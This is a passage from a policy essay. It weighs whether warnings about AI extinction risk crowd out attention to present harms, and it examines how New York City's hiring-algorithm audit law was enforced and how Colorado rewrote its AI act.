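| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risks, so the participants were evidently paying attention. Six of the seven estimates for present harms are also positive, but only one is clearly distinguishable from zero. If anything, reading that AI might destroy humanity seems to have made people slightly more likely to believe that it could also discriminate or mislead.

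The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment. It is larger than any other change on a ten-point scale, and it only just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction. People who had read about extinction seem to have thought present harms a little less serious by comparison, as the distraction argument predicts. The third experiment did not reproduce the fall, and it deserves more weight because it had more participants and each of them rated every statement instead of one per category. Its uncorrected P value of 0.45 implies that the true effect there is probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. But the third experiment had no British participants, so it could not have detected a fall confined to Britain. The paper's title says that existential narratives "do not distract", but its text reports only that there is no consistent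 evidence that they do.

Whichever headlines they had read, participants also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the two about equally only on how bad the outcome would be. These results give little support to the distraction argument's usual assumption that extinction dominates public thinking about AI.

### From opinions to institutions

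Participants answered shortly after reading five headlines, so the experiments measure a short-term effect. Years of coverage might have a larger effect, or people might get used to it. The rating scales also let participants report more concern about every risk at once, whereas a finance ministry dividing up a fixed budget can spend more on one risk only by spending less on something else. And because the control group read nothing, comparing it with the existential group measures the effect of adding extinction stories to what people read. Newspapers have limited space, and an editor who runs a story about superintelligence may drop one about a benefits algorithm. Readers would then hear less about present harms, even if extinction stories did not change their opinions.

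Hoes described the finding cautiously in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the risks of treating AI as humanlike, similarly argues that the experiments are evidence against a simple effect on individuals but do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make well-documented harms less visible.

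The claim that talk of extinction distracts institutions depends on more steps than the claim that it distracts readers. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates some of these steps, asking whether talk of existential risk makes politicians focus on the future and, if so, whether that focus takes anything away from present harms. It concludes that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though some distraction could occur. Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, went further, saying publicly in 2025 that he had been wrong about distraction. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier, mostly for reasons unrelated to surveys. In his view, AI safety and AI ethics campaigners had often benefited from each other's work since 2023, even though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

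Narayanan's judgement may well be right, but nobody has tested it as carefully as Hoes and Gilardi tested opinion. A test would have to vary how much an institution hears about superintelligence and then record what the institution does. Congressional fellowships could make this possible. Suppose sixty offices in Congress each want a policy fellow, and the organisers assign thirty of them, by lot, a specialist in extreme AI risks. The other thirty receive a specialist in something unrelated, such as water policy. Since every office gains a fellow, the comparison would isolate the effect of the fellow's subject. For two years, researchers would count the bills each office sponsors on hiring, lending or housing software, its questions on those subjects at hearings, and the hours its permanent staff spend on them. If attention to extreme risks crowds out attention to present harms, these numbers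 should be lower in the offices with the AI specialist.

The number of bills would be too small for a reliable comparison. If each office sponsored one such bill on average, the thirty water-policy offices would produce about thirty. If the other offices produced twenty, the gap could easily have arisen by chance, even though it would look like strong evidence of crowding out. Hearing questions and staff hours would be a better measure because they are more plentiful.

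Governments won't assign budgets at random, so researchers could instead collect regulators' failed requests for AI staff before and after a government sets up a frontier-AI body, and compare them with those in similar countries that didn't set one up. The finance ministry's written reasons for refusing would show whether the money went to the frontier body or the ministry was cutting spending everywhere.

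### What happened after the spring of 2023

Without a study like that, the best available evidence is what happened to work on present harms once extinction became news. Extinction became news in the weeks between the pause letter of March 2023 and 30 May, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

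An observational analysis from late 2023 looked for signs of displacement in new policies, Google searches, the Twitter followings of prominent critics, foundation grants, and the history of environmentalism. Its author works in AI governance and admits to being closer to the people who worry about extinction.

Searches for present harms mostly went up. After the surge of extinction coverage, they were higher than in the months between ChatGPT's launch and the surge, by 0.5 standard deviations for "algorithmic bias", 1.0 for "AI ethics" and 1.3 for copyright. Interest in AI of every kind was growing at the time, so the analysis also used a regression to separate the influence of existential risk from that of general interest in AI. In the regression, a rise of one standard deviation in searches for existential risk was associated with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice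 League, which campaigns against biased software, and 0.4 for Emily Bender, a co-author of the *Stochastic Parrots* statement. There was no clear effect for most other topics.

Copyright was the main exception, with an estimated fall of 0.3. The analysis treats it as the only present harm that may have lost attention, but "AI ethics" also had an estimated fall of 0.1, with a margin of error (0.02 to 0.24) that excludes zero. The effect is tiny and the search term is broad, but the fall is in the direction the critics predicted.

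The Ford Foundation increased its funding for the critics' own organisations. It gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, nearly four times as much per year. Its support for DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, but did not say over what period. Prominent critics also gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before.

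On policy, the analysis relied on the attention to present harms in Biden's executive order and on a run of bipartisan bills in Congress about workers' rights, deepfakes and elections. Introducing a bill takes little effort, though. The British AI Safety Summit of November 2023 better supports the critics' argument. Three of its four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to extinction, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers had explained beforehand that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle bias. That division of labour is reasonable if those other bodies do address it.

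These indicators can rule out a sudden collapse of interest in present harms, but not much more. They cover only about half a year, and foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so Ford may have settled on its August awards before extinction was in the news. Search traffic and Twitter followers measure how well known critics are, which can rise even while labour inspectors lose staff. The regression assumes that no unmeasured event affected both kinds of search, which is hard to believe because a single Senate hearing could affect both. It also estimates that extinction coverage slightly reduced searches for Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, which suggests that some of the small effects are noise.

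The comparison with environmentalism is even looser. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, but rich countries largely got theirs under control before they took up climate change. In those countries, at least, the order of events doesn't fit the idea that climate change drew attention away from air pollution.

### Which warnings move people to act

Some people who want action on extinction risk have studied which warnings work. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans over two days in October 2025. Its four authors believe that AI could cause human extinction, and they want a public movement to demand rules against it. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which researches and campaigns on public attitudes to AI, one for the agency Blue State, and one for the think tank Centre for Future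 Generations.

The survey tested three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk. Each respondent answered fifteen questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Unlike the rating scales in the Zurich experiments, this method forces people to choose, so a message can gain only at the expense of others.

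Jobs came first and children second. Weapons did modestly well. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. It ranked highest among people aged 18 to 24, who placed it fourth of six.

The ranking of the middle themes depends heavily on wording. One mental-health message, in which a user complains that an AI therapist made them doubt what was real, scored so badly that it lowered the whole theme's score. Without it, mental health would have scored about zero, meaning that people picked its messages as best and worst equally often. With only three messages per theme, a clumsy sentence about extinction could have lowered that theme's score in the same way, though the low scores across so many groups make this explanation less likely. Picking a message on a screen is also very different from joining a protest. In focus groups, people cared a great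 deal about jobs but seldom saw them as a political issue, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children to build support for policies that also reduce extreme risks. If campaigners take this advice, some well-funded groups will begin campaigning on present harms. Whether this helps the people harmed will depend on which policies the groups ask for.

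The paper also reports that the public thinks little about AI policy. In surveys of about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the British summit, and rose only in August 2025, after news of a present harm, suicides involving chatbots. Low public interest also limits what can be inferred about policy from the Zurich result. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research finding that when the public pays little attention to an issue, elites and institutions largely determine the outcome. If that holds here, whether extinction crowds out present harms in policy depends mostly on the opinions of a few hundred officials, legislators and lobbyists, rather than those of the people who answered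 surveys on Prolific.

### How 272 experts rank the risks

Specialists are closer to those circles. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in repeated rounds, see one another's anonymous answers and reasons after each round, and can then change their own. 214 experts completed all three rounds. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design.

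For each risk in which they claimed expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. They did this once for "business as usual", with no new measures specific to AI, and once for a world in which governments and companies take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. Under business as usual, the risks with the highest average severity were dangerous capabilities in AI systems, competition between developers or states, weapons and cyberattacks, the concentration of power, and false information, all scoring between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5.

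All the experts also named the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks led with 27 percent, followed by concentration of power (24 percent), large-scale disinformation and surveillance (22 percent), and then dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared reality, which tied at just under 22 percent. These answers don't resemble those of a profession fixated on superintelligence, since disinformation and surveillance are present harms and fewer than a third of the panel named any single risk. Unfair discrimination, however, is missing from the top five on both measures.

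One of the 24 categories is "governance failure", which Saeri and colleagues define as regulation and oversight that fail to keep pace with AI, so that nobody can manage its risks properly. This is close to the complaint that deployed AI is ungoverned, and 155 of the experts claimed expertise in it, more than in any other category except the lack of transparency. The paper gives one range, 14 to 17 percent, for the chance of catastrophe under business as usual for governance failure and competitive dynamics. The figure for competitive dynamics is 16.6 percent, so the one for governance failure must be about 14.

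The 14 percent figure is the average probability the experts gave to inadequate oversight leading to *catastrophic* harm by 2030. It is not the chance that governance will fail, or the share of experts who think it has failed. The experts disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe, which the average does not show. It would be 14 percent whether they all said 14 or half said 28 and half said zero. With pragmatic precautions, the figure falls to somewhere between 5 and 10 percent.

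An outcome counts as "catastrophic" if it kills over a million people, costs more than $100 billion, or does comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers on $100,000 a year each lost a year's work, the loss would reach the threshold, even if the future went well for almost everyone else. Readers who take "catastrophic" to mean mass death will therefore overestimate how much of it the panel expected.

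The categories also overlap. Poor oversight seldom hurts anyone by itself, but it makes a cyberattack or a discriminatory lending system more likely to go unchecked, so the same disaster could count under several categories. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) therefore warns against combining the probabilities into a single figure. The panel put 18 of the 24 risks at 10 percent or more, and adding those up would give a chance of catastrophe of at least 180 percent.

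The individual figures may also be too high. The respondents volunteered for a survey on AI risk, so they are probably more worried than their colleagues, and each rated only the risks in their own specialty. Earlier forecasting research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do. Forecasters in tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 percent, though they were using a much stricter definition of catastrophe, in one case 800 million deaths.

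The experts agreed more about who is exposed and who should act. For nearly all the risks, they judged AI users and the people affected by others' use of AI to be highly or extremely vulnerable, but mostly gave affected people only minimal or moderate responsibility for fixing the problem. One expert gave the example of a bank with a biased lending system, where the bank is highly vulnerable but the person it refuses is more so, despite never having used the AI. The panel assigned most of the responsibility to the developers of general-purpose models and to "governance actors", which include governments, regulators and standards bodies. It did not divide the work among them, so its answer would be of limited use in deciding whether a complaint about the bank should go to a financial regulator, an equality agency or an AI institute.

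## New York City's hiring-algorithm law

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) bars employers from screening job applicants with certain kinds of software unless an independent auditor has tested the software for bias within the past year. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's early months, describes it as the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city began enforcing it in July 2023, before Colorado's law on automated decisions or the EU's rules for high-risk AI could apply to anyone, so there has been time to see what happens to a use-based rule after legislators pass it.

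### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a "simplified output" about a person, such as a score, ranking or recommendation. The output must also "substantially assist or replace" the employer's own judgement about whom to hire or promote. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces the law, defined "substantially assist" in its final rule. A tool counts only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

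Suppose two companies use the same software to help choose among finalists. One weights the software's score at 40 percent and an interview and a writing test at 30 percent each. The other weights all three equally and never uses the score alone to decide a case. Only the first company needs an audit, although applicants would notice no difference.

The law also covers a tool only if a computer helped determine what it looks for and how much each factor counts, so a keyword filter that a manager set up by hand is probably exempt. Software that searches a database of CVs for people to approach is not covered either, because nobody in the database has yet applied for a particular job. The job must generally be tied to an office in the city, though it can be remote.

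### The bias audit

An employer with a covered tool needs an auditor who did not help build, sell or use it, and who does not work for or have a financial stake in the employer or the vendor. The city keeps no list of approved auditors. The auditor normally uses records of how the tool treated real applicants, and several employers can pool their records. If there are too few, the auditor can use test data but must explain where it came from.

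The auditor calculates a selection rate, the share of applicants the tool moved on to the next stage, for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. The numbers below are invented.

| Group (invented figures) | Applied | Moved on | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 400 | 120 | 30% | 30 ÷ 30 = 1.00 |
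| Women | 300 | 75 | 25% | 25 ÷ 30 = 0.83 |

If the tool gives scores instead of choosing people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median.

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests disparate impact and deserves a closer look. The invented employer's ratio of 0.83 is above that threshold, but it leaves out applicants who did not state their sex. The auditor must report how many there were, but may not guess their sex or include them in the calculation. Suppose there were another 100 such applicants, all of them women, and the tool moved only five of them on. The true rate for women would then be 80 out of 400, or 20 percent, and the ratio would drop to 0.67. These assumptions are pessimistic, but nothing the employer has to publish would rule them out.

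A low ratio has no consequences under Local Law 144 itself. DCWP's rule illustrates the calculation with an imaginary tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33, meaning they score above the median a third as often as Hispanic men, the highest-scoring group. An employer who published that figure and gave proper notice could keep using the tool without breaking this law, though the employer might well be breaking the older laws against discrimination.

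The law also doesn't require the audit to cover anything beyond race and sex. A fifty-year-old applicant who suspects that hiring software rejects her because of her age would learn nothing about that from even a careful audit limited to those two categories.

### What applicants learn, and what employers risk

Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit in the jobs section of its website, including the number of applicants in each group, the rates and the ratios. At least ten business days ahead, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. A general notice on the website is enough. The notice must explain how to ask for a different selection process, but Local Law 144 does not require the employer to provide one.

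An employer who breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. Applicants receive none of this money and gain no new right to sue, though they keep their existing rights. The law places no duties on the vendor that built the tool.

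An applicant can complain to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), but the city tells people to include the name and type of the tool. She is unlikely to know these unless the employer has already given her the notice, so applicants who never received it have the most to complain about and are the least able to fill in the complaint.

### Why nobody could measure compliance

In the autumn of 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for these audits and notices as if they were looking for work. They had half an hour per employer to check its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. *Null Compliance* reports that of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice, and 11 had posted both. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

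Eighteen out of 391 is about 5 percent, which may be too high for employers in general. The researchers drew their sample from a list that included employers identified in a pilot study, which had already found 14 employers' audits. The study also erred in the other direction, because the students did not apply for any jobs and would have missed notices sent by email.

According to *Null Compliance*, the lack of a posted audit does not prove that the other 95 percent of employers broke the law. The paper calls this problem "null compliance." An employer with no audit on its website may not use hiring software, or may give the software's score too little weight for the law to apply. It may never have heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It may have posted the audit somewhere obscure, or paid for one and decided not to publish it. Some of these employers are within the law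 and some are breaking it, but applicants cannot tell which. Since outsiders cannot count the employers that the law covers, they cannot calculate what share comply.

The researchers also wrote to the employers, with help from the consumer organisation Consumer Reports. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. They may have been right, but the law has no formal procedure for challenging an employer's judgement on this. Checking it would require knowing how each company weighs a score against an interview, which companies do not publish.

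In the audits that employers posted, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But in a companion study, auditors told interviewers that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then kept it private. One employer had posted a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups and taken it down before the students began. This evidence doesn't prove that employers hide bad results, and the employer that took down its report may have stopped using the tool.

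Employers still have a strong incentive to hide poor audit results. Posting an impact ratio of 0.6 gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue the employer for discrimination, while posting nothing risks a modest fine, and only if someone works out that the law required a posting. The federal government's retreat from disparate-impact enforcement in 2025 reduced the risk from regulators, but not from private suits like the one against Workday.

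### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of how DCWP had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The auditors called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the auditors interviewed officials at DCWP, the city's technology office and its human rights commission. The auditors also posed as members of the public with complaints about hiring software, looked for leads in federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints, and repeated DCWP's check of employers' published audits.

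New Yorkers can complain to the city by calling 311. Seventy-five percent of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. Most of the calls did not appear in the city's records as complaints about hiring software, so DCWP could not have discovered the problem by looking through its files.

These results cast doubt on what the agency had told the city council six months earlier. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) said that DCWP had not received a significant number of complaints about the law and would continue its "education-first approach". The low number of complaints offers little reassurance, because applicants generally did not know when software had assessed them and generally could not get through to the agency.

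DCWP had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and whether the employer had posted the results properly. One company could account for several of the 17, and nobody has ruled on any of them. Still, differences of legal opinion are unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

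DCWP had found the 32 companies in publications from Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed employers with published audits. These companies had made at least some effort to comply, yet the agency still missed most of what the auditors noticed. It did not check the much larger group that had posted nothing.

DCWP had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for its investigations and could have asked the city's Office of Technology and Innovation for technical help. DLA Piper reports that DCWP did not use the workbook or consult the office when deciding whether the companies had broken the law.

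### The city's reply and enforcement since

DCWP agreed to ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training and tracking, more use of the technology office, and investigations that include interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a way of finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations the auditors identified.

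In its defense, the agency said that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its resources were limited. The first argument is circular, because an agency that waits for complaints and won't find out why it gets so few is unlikely to find such evidence. The second is more persuasive, since Mayuga had told the council that DCWP was not expert in AI or discrimination, and that the administration in office when the law passed had provided no new resources to make up for this.

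Some of this changed in January 2026, when Zohran Mamdani became mayor and his appointee Samuel Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over DCWP. The agency now has a larger budget, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before DCWP contacts them.

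The new leadership's first prominent cases, as listed in Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026), date from January and February 2026, and none came under Local Law 144. They include a lawsuit against a delivery company over its couriers' wages, a settlement of more than $5 million with food-delivery platforms, and a judgment against an employment agency that had charged job seekers prohibited fees. The agency must pay more than $2.2 million in penalties and nearly $1 million in restitution.

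DCWP was also protecting job seekers in the employment-agency case. A job seeker who pays an illegal fee knows how much she paid and to whom, and the city can get the money back for her. If a biased algorithm rejects her, she may know only that she didn't get an interview, and Local Law 144 provides no restitution even if DCWP proves that the employer never had an audit.

The city has continued to make rules about AI. Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, reports an October proposal that would require businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with an automated system and to offer them a person instead. New York City's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools, including automated hiring tools, affect employees. Neither measure fixes the older law, but the study could finally provide some information about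 how widely employers use the tools.

### The city's own AI

The Comptroller has found similar weaknesses in how the city government oversees its own use of AI. A 2023 audit, which sampled agencies including the police and the child-welfare service, described "incomplete and ad hoc approaches". In August 2026 a follow-up concluded that the Office of Technology and Innovation had only partly implemented each of the audit's three recommendations. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city still has no complete inventory of its AI tools and no formal process for handling public concerns about them. Smart Cities Dive adds that the office has not finished its requirements for approving tools or its procedures for monitoring their accuracy and bias.

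The city replied that its latest annual report on algorithmic tools, published in March, documented a record number. That is progress, but agencies themselves decide what to report, much as private employers decide whether Local Law 144 applies to them. The council has also required the administration to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026 to assess agencies' tools and take public complaints. By late August the city had budgeted for six posts but announced little else.

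These findings also matter for the hiring law because DCWP has promised to consult the Office of Technology and Innovation for expertise. The office has not settled how to check the city's own software for bias, so it may be less able to help with employers' software than the Comptroller's recommendations imply.

### Why the law achieved so little

Local Law 144 clearly supplies one of the five parts of effective oversight, a responsible body. It also supplies a rule, but the rule mainly requires disclosure, so employers can publish a terrible result and keep using the algorithm. Information is the weakest part, even though the law's main purpose is to provide it. An applicant who does find evidence of discrimination must take it to the city's human rights commission or to court, because this law offers her no remedy.

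DCWP's power to act is harder to judge. *Null Compliance* states that the law does not let DCWP investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller's auditors concluded that the agency can act without a complaint and rarely does. The auditors' view seems better. Local Law 144 does not mention inspections, but according to the law firm WilmerHale, DCWP's commissioner can issue subpoenas. The agency could probably have asked a sample of large employers what software they use and how much weight they give its results.

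That possibility also affects how much blame the narrow definition deserves. The definition explains why students and applicants could not tell what an employer's silence meant, and it probably let many employers lawfully avoid an audit. But DCWP could have found out whose silence was lawful by asking questions. It relied instead on complaints from people who mostly could not know they had anything to complain about, through a phone line that usually sent them elsewhere. The evidence best supports reliance on complaints as the explanation, with the definition a close second because it made complaints so hard to substantiate.

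A lack of technical expertise only partly explains DCWP's weak enforcement. It made judging an auditor's choice of data difficult, but checking whether an employer has posted all the required figures, or whether the auditor has a stake in the vendor, is ordinary regulatory work. The agency also didn't use its own workbook or the help available from the technology office. A general staff shortage is a more plausible explanation, because waiting for complaints takes few staff and the city gave DCWP no additional money to enforce the law.

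Attention to distant risks does not seem to have played any part. The council passed the law in 2021, and the city failed to fund it that year. DCWP was already revising the definition of a covered tool "to ensure greater focus" in December 2022, three months before the pause letter. Enforcement was becoming more vigorous when warnings of extinction reached the council. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) describes an October 2026 hearing at which Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, testified that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on its present path. Levine spoke at the same hearing, and about two weeks later his agency proposed the chatbot rule. One hearing proves little, but this sequence does not fit the claim that concern about distant risks crowds out action on present harms.

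If anything crowded out enforcement of the hiring law, it was probably other present harms. DCWP also enforces other city laws, including those on delivery workers' pay, shop and fast-food schedules, and deceptive selling. An understaffed agency has good reason to help a courier who can show what an app failed to pay him before a job applicant who can't tell whether software scored her.

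## Colorado's law on automated decisions and the state laws on frontier models

Colorado's 2024 AI Act (SB 24-205) would have made companies take care that their software did not discriminate, while New York City's law only made them publish test results. Legislators repealed the Act in May 2026, before anyone had enforced it. Around the same time, California, New York and Illinois passed laws on frontier models. If crowding out happened anywhere in American law, this is a likely place.

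### The law that never took effect

SB 24-205 applied to "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made or substantially influenced important decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, health care, insurance and credit. Companies that built or used these systems had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) describes the act as the first comprehensive state AI law and lists its other main obligations as risk-management programmes, yearly impact assessments and disclosures to consumers.

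The duty of care was the ambitious part of Colorado's law. Under it, an employer that knew its hiring tool passed over Asian women and kept using the tool would have risked a lawsuit from the state attorney general.

Governor Jared Polis signed the Act in May 2024, with reservations. *Colorado Act Legislation*, by the law firm Taft, reports that business groups objected to the cost and that many technology companies warned the Act would drive firms out of Colorado. The Act was due to take effect on 1 February 2026, but at a special session in August 2025 legislators failed to agree on a rewrite and moved the date to 30 June 2026. In March 2026 a state panel, the Colorado AI Policy Work Group, published *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), a draft bill to replace the Act altogether.

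On 9 April Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, asked a federal court to block the Act. It argued that the Act restricted free speech, burdened trade between states, was too vague, and denied people equal protection. The last claim rested partly on the Act's exemption for discrimination meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The US Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the department argued that companies required to watch for and correct disparities would end up adjusting their systems by race and sex.

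This argument has some merit, because the crudest way to close a gap between two groups is to treat them differently. But a company can also close the gap by dropping a criterion that does not predict who will do the job well or pay the rent, as disparate-impact law has traditionally required of employers.

The lawsuit may have hastened the repeal but did not start it, since the working group's draft came first. The legislature passed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 12 May, and Polis signed it two days later. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* describes broad support from both parties. The bill's lead Senate sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, had also sponsored the 2024 Act.

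### What Colorado dropped and what it kept

SB 26-189 takes effect on 1 January 2027. It drops the 2024 Act's duty of reasonable care, risk-management programmes and impact assessments, as Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* sets out. It also drops the requirement that companies tell the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that a system had discriminated.

The new law, however, applies to any technology that processes personal data and produces something like a score, ranking or recommendation, if the output is more than a trivial factor in an important decision and affects the outcome. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the law firm Mintz considers this test broader than the old one and thinks companies may not escape it by keeping a human reviewer. The new law would probably cover an employer who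 escapes New York City's law by giving a score no more weight than an interview.

Companies that use covered software must post a notice saying so. If a decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain in plain language what it decided and what part the software played. It must also tell the person how to find out the software's name, its developer, and the types and sources of the data. This is an improvement on New York City, where applicants often cannot find out which tool assessed them.

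The person can then correct factual errors in the data, though not the score itself, and ask for a human to reconsider. The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision, and must look at the underlying evidence rather than simply defer to the software. But the company owes this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which could exempt a landlord who has already rented the flat to somebody else.

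SB 26-189 relies on older laws to prohibit discrimination, but makes those laws easier to use against software vendors. If a court finds unlawful discrimination, it must divide the fault between the vendor and the company that used the tool. A vendor is liable only if the company used the tool as the vendor intended. Contract clauses that make one of them pay for the other's discrimination are void. Holland & Knight (2026) cite this as a reason for companies to review their AI contracts immediately.

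Colorado's law on automated decisions treats several industries differently. Insurers that follow an existing state law on algorithms count as compliant, lenders can often rely on notices that federal law already requires, and health-care providers are exempt from most of the new duties except when they act as employers.

Only the attorney general can enforce the notice and review duties. He must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The law gives individuals no new right to sue but preserves their existing ones. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* gives the attorney general's department $46,190 for this work in the 2026–27 financial year, on the assumption that it needs 0.4 of a full-time employee. Half of that year falls before the law takes effect, so later budgets may be larger. Still,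 two days a week is very little for a law that covers employers, landlords and lenders throughout the state. New York City's experience suggests how such an arrangement can go wrong.

### The rules and the lawsuit

The attorney general, Phil Weiser, must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. His office filed a first draft on 11 August, published a revised one on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. The revised draft helps people who suspect that software decided their case, because it presumes that a score influenced the decision if the score was about that person, the decision-maker looked at it, and the outcome matched it. The company can rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that a person independently reviewed substantial other information.

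In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, because it would cover a careful reviewer who reaches the same conclusion as the software for separate reasons. It would, but the reviewer's employer has the records that could show those reasons, and the rejected person has none. Crenshaw makes a better point about a provision requiring companies to name every source of personal data, including the sources a data broker used, which a small landlord could hardly know.

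Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups also asked for more time. EPIC, a privacy organisation, joined two other consumer groups in asking for stronger rules. Weiser's office did not move the start date but said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw rightly complains that such a statement does not bind later decisions, and Weiser's final term ends in January 2027.

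For now, the attorney general cannot enforce the law against anyone. On 27 April the court approved an agreement between xAI, the Justice Department and Weiser that suspended enforcement of SB 24-205 and of any replacement passed in the same session. Weiser may not open an investigation into any violation that occurs before the court rules on a request from xAI for a preliminary injunction, or in the 14 days after the ruling. xAI does not have to file that request until 28 days after the rules become final, and it had not filed it by 16 November.

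Suppose Weiser adopts the rules on 31 December, xAI files on 28 January and the judge rules on 30 April. Unless the court changes its order, the attorney general could never take action against a company for sending no notices between January and mid-May, and nobody else has the power to enforce the duty to send them.

xAI may also have much less to complain about than it did in April. The Justice Department's main objection was to the duty to look for disparities and correct them, which has gone. The new law even exempts general chatbots such as Grok if nobody markets or sets them up for important decisions and their terms of use forbid it. xAI could still argue that the required notices are compelled speech, but that is a narrower case than the one that stopped enforcement.

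### Three laws on frontier models

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, to report serious incidents, and not to punish employees who raise concerns. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act that December, and the legislature then amended it. It closely follows California's law but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

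| | Colorado SB 26-189 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
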